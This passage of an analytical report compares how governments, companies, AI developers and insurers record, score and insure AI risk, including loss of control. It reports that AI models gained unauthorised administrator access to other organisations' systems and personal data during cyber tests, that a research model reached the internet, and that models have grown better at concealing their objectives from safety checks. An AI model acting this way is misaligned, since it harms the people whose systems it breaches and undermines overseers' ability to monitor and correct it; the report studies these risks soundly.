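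The Dutch national assessment of 2022 has separate lists for slow-building threats and for "wild cards", forecasters' term for improbable events with very large effects. These lists are a useful addition to the British categories of acute and chronic risk. A gradual handover of decisions to AI would belong with the slow-building threats, while a sudden escape by an AI could be a wild card. Officials could then record the escape without first agreeing that it was likely enough to be listed with floods and power cuts. However, wild cards can easily be treated as curiosities unless someone is required to review them and move them into the main assessment as the evidence grows.

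Ireland covers national risks in two documents. Emergency planners produce one, which places hazards on a likelihood-impact matrix. The prime minister's department produces the other, the *Overview of Strategic Risks*, which covers broader dangers to the country and lists AI without scoring it. The government has published strategic overviews since 2014, following a banking crisis that severely damaged the economy. Listing a risk without a score can prompt ministers and the public to discuss it before anyone knows how to measure it. But, as with Britain's chronic category, ministers cannot weigh unscored risks against scored ones.

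Australia does not publish a national risk assessment. Its officials may have considered AI carefully in private, but outsiders cannot check what they included or why, and local planners have no public scenario to work from.

### Whether the gaps have closed

Two surveys from 2023 found that these omissions were part of a wider pattern. The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found that five national assessments left out almost all of the largest risks. Kevin Kohler of ETH Zurich compared nine and found that they included few global catastrophes. Both surveys are now out of date because governments have published new editions and AI has changed a great deal.

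Little has changed in the newer documents. Britain's 2026 register still has no entry for an AI catastrophe. In New Zealand, the government's draft Long-term Insights Briefing on hazards drew the same complaint as before. The Public Health Communication Centre, a research and communication group there, called the draft timely and well argued, but judged that it gave too little weight to AI, nuclear war, volcanic winter and extreme pandemics. This criticism is weaker evidence than a new survey would be, because it concerns a draft and comes from people who want more attention paid to such risks.

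The RAND assessment, the clearest exception, exists because legislators named the hazards in advance. Officials who choose their own list tend to start with risks that have data, someone responsible for them and a familiar emergency response, and AI catastrophe still lacks most of these. A law can override this tendency, but it does not bind officials who write later lists. Congress asked for scenarios with very low likelihoods, but four years later the White House told officials to avoid extreme and speculative ones.

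| Country and document | Category for AI | Scored? | Time window | Loss of control named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, National Risk Register 2026 | No entry of its own; can worsen other risks | No | Two or five years | No |
| UK, Chronic Risks Analysis | Chronic risk | No | Long term | No |
| US, Willis and colleagues | One of six global hazards | No, "deeply uncertain" | 30 years | Yes, as unaligned AI and human disempowerment |
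| US, White House order for a register | None | Every entry needs a figure | None set | No |
| US, National Risk Index | Outside its scope | No | Average year | No |
| Australia | No public assessment | – | – | – |

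## How companies record AI in their risk registers

Most companies buy their AI from others. When a bank buys a chatbot or a hospital group buys software that reads scans, someone in the risk department adds an entry to the register. The entry covers the risk to the company. Many large firms use a risk framework from COSO, a group of five American accounting and finance associations. Like ISO 31000, it measures risk against the organisation's own objectives. Its 2017 edition defines risk as the possibility that events will affect a firm's strategy and business objectives.

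In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for established risk management techniques that developers of artificial general intelligence could use, and had to leave out those that apply only to business risks.

Company registers use three terms. Inherent risk is the risk before the company does anything about it. Residual risk is what remains once the controls are working. Risk appetite is the amount of risk the board will accept to pursue the company's goals. If the residual risk exceeds the appetite, the risk's owner has to add controls, drop the activity or ask the board for an exception.

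### A sample entry

Suppose an electricity supplier with two million customers lets an AI agent answer complaints, issue refunds and change tariffs. Its risk register might contain the following entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The agent makes the same billing error on thousands of accounts before staff notice |
| Possible causes | Misread tariff rules, a faulty update from the vendor, a message that tricks the agent |
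| Owner | Director of customer operations |
| Inherent risk | 30% chance in a year, £20 million cost |
| Controls | £200 cap on refunds, staff approval for bulk changes, daily checks, an off switch |
| Residual risk | 5% chance in a year, £4 million cost |
| Appetite | Expected loss of up to £0.5 million a year |
| Review | Every six months and after each vendor update |

The controls cut the expected loss from £6 million a year to £0.2 million, which is within the company's risk appetite. The entry is good because it has an owner who can act and a review date that follows the thing most likely to change the risk.

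If the supplier buys insurance that would pay £3 million of the £4 million, its own expected loss falls to £50,000 a year, before the premium, but customers get just as many wrong bills. Under ISO 31000, this transfer counts as treating the risk. Ziosi and colleagues don't count transfer or acceptance as mitigation, because neither reduces the harm.

The entry also depends on which events the company considered. If the agent had access to the system that disconnects smart meters, an attacker or the agent itself could cause a much worse event by cutting off power to a whole region. The supplier would record its fines, compensation payments and lost customers. It would not normally record a hospital's or factory's losses from the blackout unless they could claim the money back from the supplier. If fifty suppliers used the same agent, one faulty update could affect all of them at once, but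 each register would include only one supplier's share of the losses.

### What the AI standards add

NIST, the American standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its main addition to an ordinary company register is to cover harm to people and ecosystems as well as to the organisation. Where "catastrophic risks are present", NIST advises organisations to safely stop development and deployment until they can manage the risks sufficiently.

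But NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. It sets no threshold for "catastrophic" risk and prescribes no method for detecting it, so a company that never looks for such a risk will never have to stop.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published two standards on this in the same year. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets them. It requires the company to assess the consequences of its AI system for individuals, groups and societies. An electricity supplier, for example, would have to consider the effect on a customer who loses power in January, regardless of what the outage costs the company. Certification confirms that the company has a process for assessing such consequences, but the company still decides which ones are acceptable.

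Ziosi and colleagues class both standards as primarily for narrow AI. Part of the difficulty in applying them to general-purpose models is that a safety assessor begins by stating the system's intended use. This is easy for software that reads scans, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its customers will find uses that its developer never listed.

### What companies tell investors

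Outsiders rarely see a company's risk register. The nearest public equivalent is the "risk factors" section that companies listed in the United States include in their annual reports. The rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky, but not to give each one a score, a probability or an owner.

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht University analysed more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, but paid growing attention to cyber attacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems. Many disclosures were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

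Larger companies disclose more. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in 2025 that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 share index disclosed a material AI risk, up from 12% two years earlier. Damage to reputation was the most common concern, at 38%, followed by cyber security at 20%.

Neither study has catastrophe among its main categories. At least one of the thousands of companies may well mention it, but most have little reason to. A supermarket that uses AI to order stock adds almost nothing to the risk of human extinction, and its shareholders would learn nothing useful from a warning about it.

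Companies that build advanced AI have more reason to mention it. Microsoft's 2024 annual report has a risk factor on AI, under a heading about reputational harm, competitive harm and liability. It covers flawed training methods, biased data and offensive or inaccurate output. It also states that poor practices, at Microsoft or elsewhere, could cause incidents that harm "individuals, customers, or society". The word "society" could cover almost anything from a biased hiring tool to a catastrophe, so it does not help an assessor distinguish between them.

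### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was much more explicit when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In its filing, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company writes that people inside and outside it have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI systems without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

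Anthropic also describes how a loss of control could happen. A system could take harmful actions at scale, without human intervention, because its goals differ from what people intended, because someone specified its objective badly, or because it acts to preserve itself. This could start in the company's own research, since Claude models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including research on safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns misaligned behavior in this work could introduce weaknesses into the training of future models. Anthropic also says its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

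Some of these risks have already occurred on a small scale. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cyber security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model found a password and used it to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

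The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is more unusual for its content than for its length. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in a prospectus. Several journalists remarked on the section's length, which is more than 90 pages. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 38 pages for SpaceX, a rival in AI. Mills gives 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, but Meta first sold shares in 2012. A long section also doesn't imply existential risks, since Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not expected to pose any, needed 50,400 words.

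Still, even this prospectus, the frankest corporate document on AI risk, treats harm to humanity in terms of its effect on one company, because a prospectus is meant to inform investors. In the passages Ortutay quotes, rapid progress could outpace Anthropic's safety measures, leading to safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm that "could adversely affect our business". An incident at another developer could also harm the business by provoking a public backlash.

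In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and by treating most alignment problems as routine. He has a point about the key sentence, in which Anthropic reports that "concerns have been raised" without saying whether it shares them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been less guarded elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the company adopted even the lower figure, human extinction would be one of the more likely risks in the document.

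### Capability thresholds

Developers manage these dangers mainly through their own safety frameworks. Each framework covers a few kinds of danger, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons, and sets capability thresholds, or levels of AI ability, for them. If testing shows that a model has reached a threshold, the developer must apply the safeguards stated in the framework.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an announcement of 1 September 2026, describes one such crossing. The company had thought that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber security, and after more tests it decided that Astra did. "Critical" means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the designation required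 stronger safeguards.

For the threshold, OpenAI only had to test what Astra could do. It did not need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which would have required guesses about how many people want to carry out a devastating attack, how well the defenders would cope and whether the safeguards would hold. For a risk with no history, it is a large advantage that other testers can repeat the work and that the results come before anyone suffers harm.

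Someone still has to choose the threshold. A company that sets it high accepts more risk than one that sets it low, and without a probability outsiders can't easily tell how much more. A threshold is also little help in comparing one risk with another. A minister weighing Astra against a flood could tell from the word "Critical" what the model can do, but not how likely anyone is to use it for that. Koessler and Schuett saw capability tests as an addition to ordinary risk assessment. They also strongly recommended that developers collect expert forecasts and use risk matrices to compare and prioritise risks.

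### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

The ability to speed up AI research is harder to test than hacking. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers this ability, which could shorten the time people have to notice and fix problems. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to meet the threshold. A single model could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of improvement across models could double, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline rate. The doubling counts only if AI, rather than more staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

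The measurement was very close to the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic said that the leading indicators pointed to acceleration by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. This 1.5% gap is too small to show whether the threshold was crossed, because a slightly different baseline would close it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers at METR and Anthropic who worked on the question leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

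Anthropic then announced on 10 November, in an amendment to its prospectus, that it had met the threshold. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. Both statements can be true because Anthropic based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

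Anthropic was right to take expectations into account, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. The company had warned in its first filing that it might notice an acceleration only after the fact, and a week later it added that this had happened before. But the decision now depends on a forecast that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic does not say which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. It also stopped METR from publishing its forecasts, saying they could help other developers. Using a threshold meant that Anthropic didn't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but it still had to make predictions.

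Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research and test systematically whether its models are aligned. It wants its own testers to be better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic lists more demanding measures only as recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

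A company can also change its own thresholds. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates since the previous report to the thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may well be improvements, since early thresholds were often vague. But the developer decides on them itself, whereas outside experts challenge the entries in a national assessment.

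### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

The August report also assesses, in words rather than numbers, the risk that Anthropic's models are misaligned and cause a catastrophe. It describes the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic knows about as "low", and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about as "very unlikely". If such hidden misalignment does exist, the report describes existing measures as "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

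Readers can take these words to mean quite different probabilities. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, the chance of hidden misalignment that the existing measures fail to contain is 5% × 40%, or 2%. Another reader might take them to mean 1% and 75%, which gives 1% × 25%, or 0.25%. These readings are invented. Both results are upper limits on the chance of catastrophe, because uncontained misalignment would not always lead to one. But they differ by a factor of eight, and a British risk owner would put them in different likelihood bands.

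Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Their paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they put this down mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence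 suggested.

In ordinary register terms, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the inherent risk was low, so the residual risk was low even with doubtful controls. The electricity supplier's entry instead has a high inherent risk and controls that reduce it. A single residual score would not show this difference. If a risk is low because the models can't do much harm, it will rise as they improve unless the controls improve too. Within three weeks of the review, Anthropic had said it expected its models to improve about twice as fast as the baseline.

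### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. Nuclear plants and airlines have used them for decades. To list a danger in a risk register, someone has to show that it is plausible enough, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the danger is acceptably small, so a lack of evidence counts against going ahead.

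OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any of the most advanced training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations. Ideally it would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

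OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and published the guidelines during that pause. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported firmer controls. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

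These arrangements rightly cover training, because an AI system could escape before it has any customers. A register entry about a product often starts only at launch. The weakness is that OpenAI both writes the safety argument and decides whether it is good enough, whereas in nuclear power a regulator can reject a safety case and keep the plant closed.

### The owners' losses and everyone else's

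How much a company spends on safety beyond what the law requires depends partly on what its owners stand to lose. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose everything they have invested, but creditors and victims cannot normally pursue them for more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a developer causes $5 trillion of harm, and that its owners have $50 billion at stake. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $500 million.

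| Harm if it happens | Expected loss to society | Expected loss to owners |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0.05 billion | Up to $0.05 billion |
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | Up to $0.5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | At most $0.5 billion |
| Human extinction | Beyond any sum | At most $0.5 billion |

The owners could in principle bear the whole cost of a disaster that does up to $50 billion of harm. Their loss stops growing beyond that, so in the $5 trillion case they bear at most a hundredth of the harm. Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion and would halve the chance of the $5 trillion disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce the expected harm to society by $25 billion but the owners' expected loss by only $0.25 billion, so owners who consider only their own money will refuse to pay for it.

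A more valuable company has better incentives. If the same owners had $1 trillion at stake, their expected loss would be $10 billion, and spending $2 billion to halve it would be well worthwhile. They would still refuse a measure that cost $10 billion, even though society would gain $25 billion from it.

Defenders of the present system reply that a company bears much of the harm it causes, because victims can sue, governments can fine or restrict it, and customers can leave. Anthropic's prospectus is good evidence for this, since the company tells investors there that a serious incident at any developer could hurt Anthropic's business in these ways. Fear of scandal probably makes developers more careful, and the argument is strong for harms of a few billion dollars.

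A company's financial incentive to prevent harm weakens as the potential harm grows, because courts can't collect more than the company has. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, which would cover less than 3% of a $5 trillion claim. Insurance might not cover the rest, since Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The threat of losing customers also adds no further deterrent once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company.

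A company would face no lawsuits, fines or lost sales after a harm that nobody survived, so only pressure applied beforehand can work. A regulator can demand safeguards or withhold permission, provided that it recognises the danger in time.

Courts might also make AI developers pay for a catastrophe before it happens. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. If one in every 1,000 such incidents would turn into a $5 trillion disaster, each should carry an extra $5 billion in damages. But a judge would need to believe the one-in-1,000 figure, and the lack of a known probability is the problem that capability thresholds are supposed to avoid.

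The people who run AI companies would die in an extinction too, and so would their families. This gives them a reason for caution that share prices don't reflect, and many of them clearly take it seriously. But each company can tell itself that a less careful rival will build the same system anyway, so holding back would cost money without saving anyone. Anthropic's reluctance to adopt the most demanding safeguards on its own fits this pattern, whatever its motives.

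In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Trustees with no financial interest in the company generally elect a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a good governance body but not a safety body. The balancing duty is also hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, the people affected by the company's conduct cannot sue to enforce it. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

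## What insurers list, price and exclude

Companies can pass part of their AI risk to insurers, as the electricity supplier in the earlier example did when it bought cover for billing errors. Insurers have to set the price of cover before anyone claims, so they try to identify new kinds of loss early, which is how they compile their lists of emerging risks.

For *SONAR 2025* (2025), staff at Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), picked eight emerging risks that seemed new, fast-moving or urgent. They look for early signals with monitoring tools and research, then vet the candidates with advice from outside scientists, clients and other insurers. Swiss Re gives each risk a time horizon and rates its impact from 0 to 4 on six parts of the business: property, specialty lines such as crop and cyber insurance, casualty (mostly liability), life and health, financial markets,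 and insurers' own operations.

Extreme heat, for instance, can lead to property claims by buckling railway lines, specialty claims by ruining harvests, and casualty claims by giving outdoor workers heatstroke. An underwriter, who decides what to insure and at what price, can use the entry to raise a premium, rewrite a clause or buy reinsurance before the claims arrive.

The entries have no likelihood score, and the impact score measures harm to the insurance industry, not to the public. Swiss Re notes that the people most vulnerable to heat often live where few have life or health insurance, so their deaths would hardly affect the rating. Similarly, an AI disaster could be enormous and still cost insurers little if their policies didn't cover it.

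### Where AI appears on the lists

Several SONAR entries involve AI. Swiss Re rates deepfakes and disinformation as a high-impact risk in the short term, partly because fraudsters can alter photos to make false motor claims. It gives medium ratings to new healthcare technology and shortages of skilled workers, both linked to AI. A passage on digital technology reports that AI incidents rose by more than 60% from 2023 to 2024. It divides the losses into bias, breaches of law, malicious use and malfunctions, with examples including copyright infringement and self-driving car accidents.

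Swiss Re's SONAR 2025 lists eight emerging risks and five that already affect insurers, and none of them is loss of control over AI. The omission is weak evidence about Swiss Re's views, because it repeats a subject in SONAR only if the subject has changed significantly. The 2023 edition covered the hacking of widely used AI systems and the 2024 edition covered AI's unintended effects on insurance, both as high-impact risks. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December.

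Swiss Re Institute returned to the subject this year with *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026), an analysis rather than a survey. The harms it covers are cyber attacks, fraud, faulty or biased algorithms, intellectual property disputes and interruptions to business without physical damage. It also warns that growing reliance on a few cloud and AI providers creates accumulation risk, the danger that many claims arrive together. According to Global Reinsurance, these claims could build up across cyber, liability and business interruption policies. This is a systemic risk, but it comes from systems failing or being compromised by attackers, not from the kind of loss of control that worries AI researchers.

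Surveys are a better guide to what the whole profession thinks, if the question is clear. *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results* (Bean and Hall, 2026) reports on the 19th annual survey by two North American actuarial organisations. More than 350 people took part in January 2026, including over 100 chief risk officers, chief actuaries and other senior figures. They chose from 17 risks the one likely to have the greatest impact on their own organisation. The AI entry, "artificial intelligence adverse outcomes", covers losses from any harm, intended or not, that progress in AI does to people, companies, ecosystems or economies.

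This definition is broad enough to include loss of control, but a respondent worried about chatbot lawsuits would choose the same entry as one worried about human extinction. Among the senior group, 8% chose AI for 2026 and 27% chose it for three or more years ahead. AI also places higher in the World Economic Forum's ten-year ranking than in its two-year ranking. Li reports in *CAS and SOA Publish 2026 Emerging Risks Survey* that AI came first among all respondents.

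At consulting firms, 53% of the senior group chose AI as the greatest longer-term risk, compared with 18% at property and casualty insurers. Bean and Hall attribute the consultants' concern to their business, because consulting firms sell software and professional services and will feel AI's effects early. A global catastrophe would hit both kinds of firm, so the gap suggests that respondents were thinking more about commercial exposure than about catastrophe. Respondents could also write in their own risk, and the few who did most often named social inflation, the growth of liability claims beyond what economic causes explain.

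The senior group expected cyber events and AI together to have more long-term impact than any other combination. This is closer to what happened in the summer, when AI agents hacked other organisations, although the survey took place months earlier.

A high place on an emerging-risk list also reflects novelty. Climate risks have fallen in the actuaries' ranking, and Bean and Hall think this may be because insurers now measure and manage them as ordinary business, not because the danger has shrunk. AI's position above climate change therefore doesn't mean actuaries expect AI to do more harm.

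AI rose most sharply in the Risk Barometer from the German insurer Allianz, where it went from tenth place to second, behind cyber incidents, with 32% of responses. Allianz (2026) polled 3,338 risk management experts from 97 countries and territories. The questionnaire option was "Artificial intelligence", with implementation challenges, liability and misinformation as examples, which would steer most people towards everyday business problems. Allianz groups the answers into operational, legal and reputational risks. It lists "misaligned systems" under operational risks, alongside business interruption and errors that spread through automated workflows, so the phrase probably means software that does the wrong job.

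Allianz also asked which "black swan" or "perfect storm" was most plausible within five years. Its article on AI highlights the answer chosen by 19% of respondents, a quantum computing breakthrough that defeats current encryption.

For its *Future Risks Report* (2025), the French insurer AXA asked 3,600 experts from 57 countries to rank risks by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years, a criterion closer to a government's concerns. AI and big data came fourth, according to Risk & Insurance's *The Fragmentation Factor*. In October 2026 they rose to first place among the experts, above climate change, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AI overtakes climate change as top global threat*. AXA's criterion includes harm to people without insurance, but "AI and big data" is broad enough that someone worried only about privacy could choose it.

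| List | Whose losses | Time horizon | What "AI" means | Loss of control named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONAR 2025 | Insurers | Short or medium term | Fraud, liability, malfunctions | No |
| Swiss Re Institute, 2026 | Insurers and the economy | Coming years | Cyber, liability, shared providers | No |
| Bean and Hall | Respondent's organisation | 2026, and three or more years | Any negative consequence | No, but the definition allows it |
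| Allianz | Companies | The year ahead | Implementation, liability, misinformation | No |

Risk professionals clearly take AI seriously, but these lists can't show how many expect an AI catastrophe, because respondents couldn't choose it as a separate entry.

### Exclusions and new cover

Insurers are more specific in their policies. In November 2025, the American insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators for permission to limit their exposure to claims arising from chatbots and AI agents, according to TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025). WR Berkley proposed the widest restriction, which would apply to any claim resulting from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*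 describes the company's "Absolute" exclusion for several specialty types of liability policy as the first of its kind.

In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, added optional exclusions for generative AI to its general liability forms. Insurers can choose not to use them, and many policies still cover AI losses.

Part of the purpose is to remove ambiguity. Older policies often don't mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for losses they never priced. This happened with "silent cyber", cyber losses under policies written for other risks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance.

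Insurers also expect more claims. According to The Decoder, AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase. Insurers normally respond to more claims by raising prices, but they worry more about many claims arriving at once. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* describes these systemic, correlated losses as the industry's main concern. According to a guide for risk managers from the insurer Chubb, AI could cause such losses because errors repeat across many transactions, incidents develop faster than people can respond, and companies depend on the same suppliers.

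Chubb excludes AI risks more selectively than WR Berkley. According to the Marketing AI Institute, it covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients at once. A shop could be covered if its chatbot misquotes a price, but perhaps not if a faulty update breaks the chatbots of ten thousand shops.

Other insurers are selling the cover that ordinary policies now leave out. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, working with the London insurance market Lloyd's, introduced a policy for AI failures. It could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. An insurer can test a chatbot before setting the premium and track its error rate afterwards, but it can't collect such data on a catastrophe that has never happened.

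If the electricity supplier's insurer added an AI exclusion, the supplier's expected loss would return to £0.2 million a year. That is still within its risk appetite of £0.5 million, so the register would not require the supplier to respond to the lost cover.

### When a thousand customers depend on one model

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay £1 million if the customer's AI system fails. Each system has about a 1% chance of failing in a given year, so the insurer should expect to pay about £10 million a year. Its risk of paying far more than that depends on whether the systems fail separately or together.

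| How failures happen | Average claims per year | One-in-200 loss | Chance of losing £1 billion in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system has a separate 1% chance | £10 million | £19 million | Practically zero |
| All use one model, with a 1% chance of failing for everyone | £10 million | £1 billion | 1 in 100 |
| Each has a separate 0.9% chance, plus a 0.1% chance that all fail together | £10 million | £18 million | 1 in 1,000 |

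The one-in-200 loss is the amount that the insurer has no more than a 0.5% chance of exceeding in a year. When failures are independent, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so even a bad year brings only 19 claims, and selling more policies makes the result steadier. When all the customers share one model, the insurer usually pays nothing but owes £1 billion in a year when the model fails, and every extra policy adds to that loss.

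The mixed case is the most realistic, and it shows why Chubb's approach is sensible. An insurer that excludes the shared failure avoids the £1 billion loss and can still cover the individual failures, which cost it about £9 million a year. Its customers then bear the loss from a shared failure themselves.

### The one-in-200 rule

Since 2016, the European Union's Solvency II rules have required insurers to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200 loss, meaning all but the worst 0.5% of outcomes over one year. Britain has kept the same standard. In the example, premiums of £10 million would cover the average year and, if failures were independent, the insurer would need another £9 million to meet the one-in-200 loss.

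In the mixed case, the insurer would need only £8 million, even though it now has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing £1 billion. The shared failure is rarer than the one-in-200 level used to set the capital, so it barely changes the calculation, and its size makes no difference. If the policies paid out £100 million each in a shared failure, the possible loss would rise to £100 billion and the required capital would stay at £8 million.

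Switzerland uses a different rule, based on the average loss in the worst 1% of years. Under that rule, the mixed portfolio's figure would be about £116 million, compared with £19 million for the independent one, because the billion-pound loss raises the average. This gives Swiss insurers a financial reason to think about rare disasters, but only those that someone has put into the model with an estimated probability.

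There is a good case for the European standard, because insurers that had to hold capital against every conceivable disaster would charge far more for ordinary cover or stop selling it. Solvency II also requires insurers to assess their own risks more broadly, which can include stress tests of rarer events. But a regulator could properly find an insurer solvent even if nobody had considered an AI catastrophe.

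Premiums are also an unreliable warning. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) reports that cyber insurance rates fell for a fourth consecutive year, even though AI has made attacks faster and easier. Competition may explain the fall better than insurers' judgement of the danger. Pricing is also getting harder because AI amplifies existing dangers and creates new ones, according to a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen described in *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026). The Reinsurance News account of Swiss Re's analysis reports that data on AI losses remain very limited but should improve.

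### Proposals for catastrophe cover

Private insurers faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. The United States responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires the operator of a large reactor to buy private insurance, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, all the reactor operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides how to compensate the victims. Because every operator pays for a serious accident at any plant, each has a reason to care about its rivals' safety.

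*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a staged federal backstop on this model for catastrophic, correlated AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. It also recommends that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against auditable standards, so that insurers could base their prices on the results.

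The nuclear figures would need to change a great deal for AI. More than 90 American reactors share the cost of the pool, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. Six developers would each have to contribute about $2.7 billion to reach $16 billion, which the largest developers could afford. But $16 billion is only 0.3% of the $5 trillion disaster in the earlier example, so taxpayers or the victims would bear nearly all of the loss. If the government promised to cover that loss without charging for it, it would be subsidising the risk.

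Investors could add some private money through catastrophe bonds, which pay a high rate of interest but lose investors their money if a specified disaster occurs. Willard (2026), in *Interconnected systemic risks highlight need to expand ILS capacity*, reports on an analysis in which Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics argue for more insurance-linked securities, the group of investments that includes these bonds, as AI and supply chains create new routes for systemic losses. Buyers would still want to know the probability of an AI catastrophe before they agreed on an interest rate, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

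The more basic objection is that insurance cannot compensate people for an existential catastrophe. After human extinction there would be no claimants, and after a permanent collapse the money would probably be worthless.

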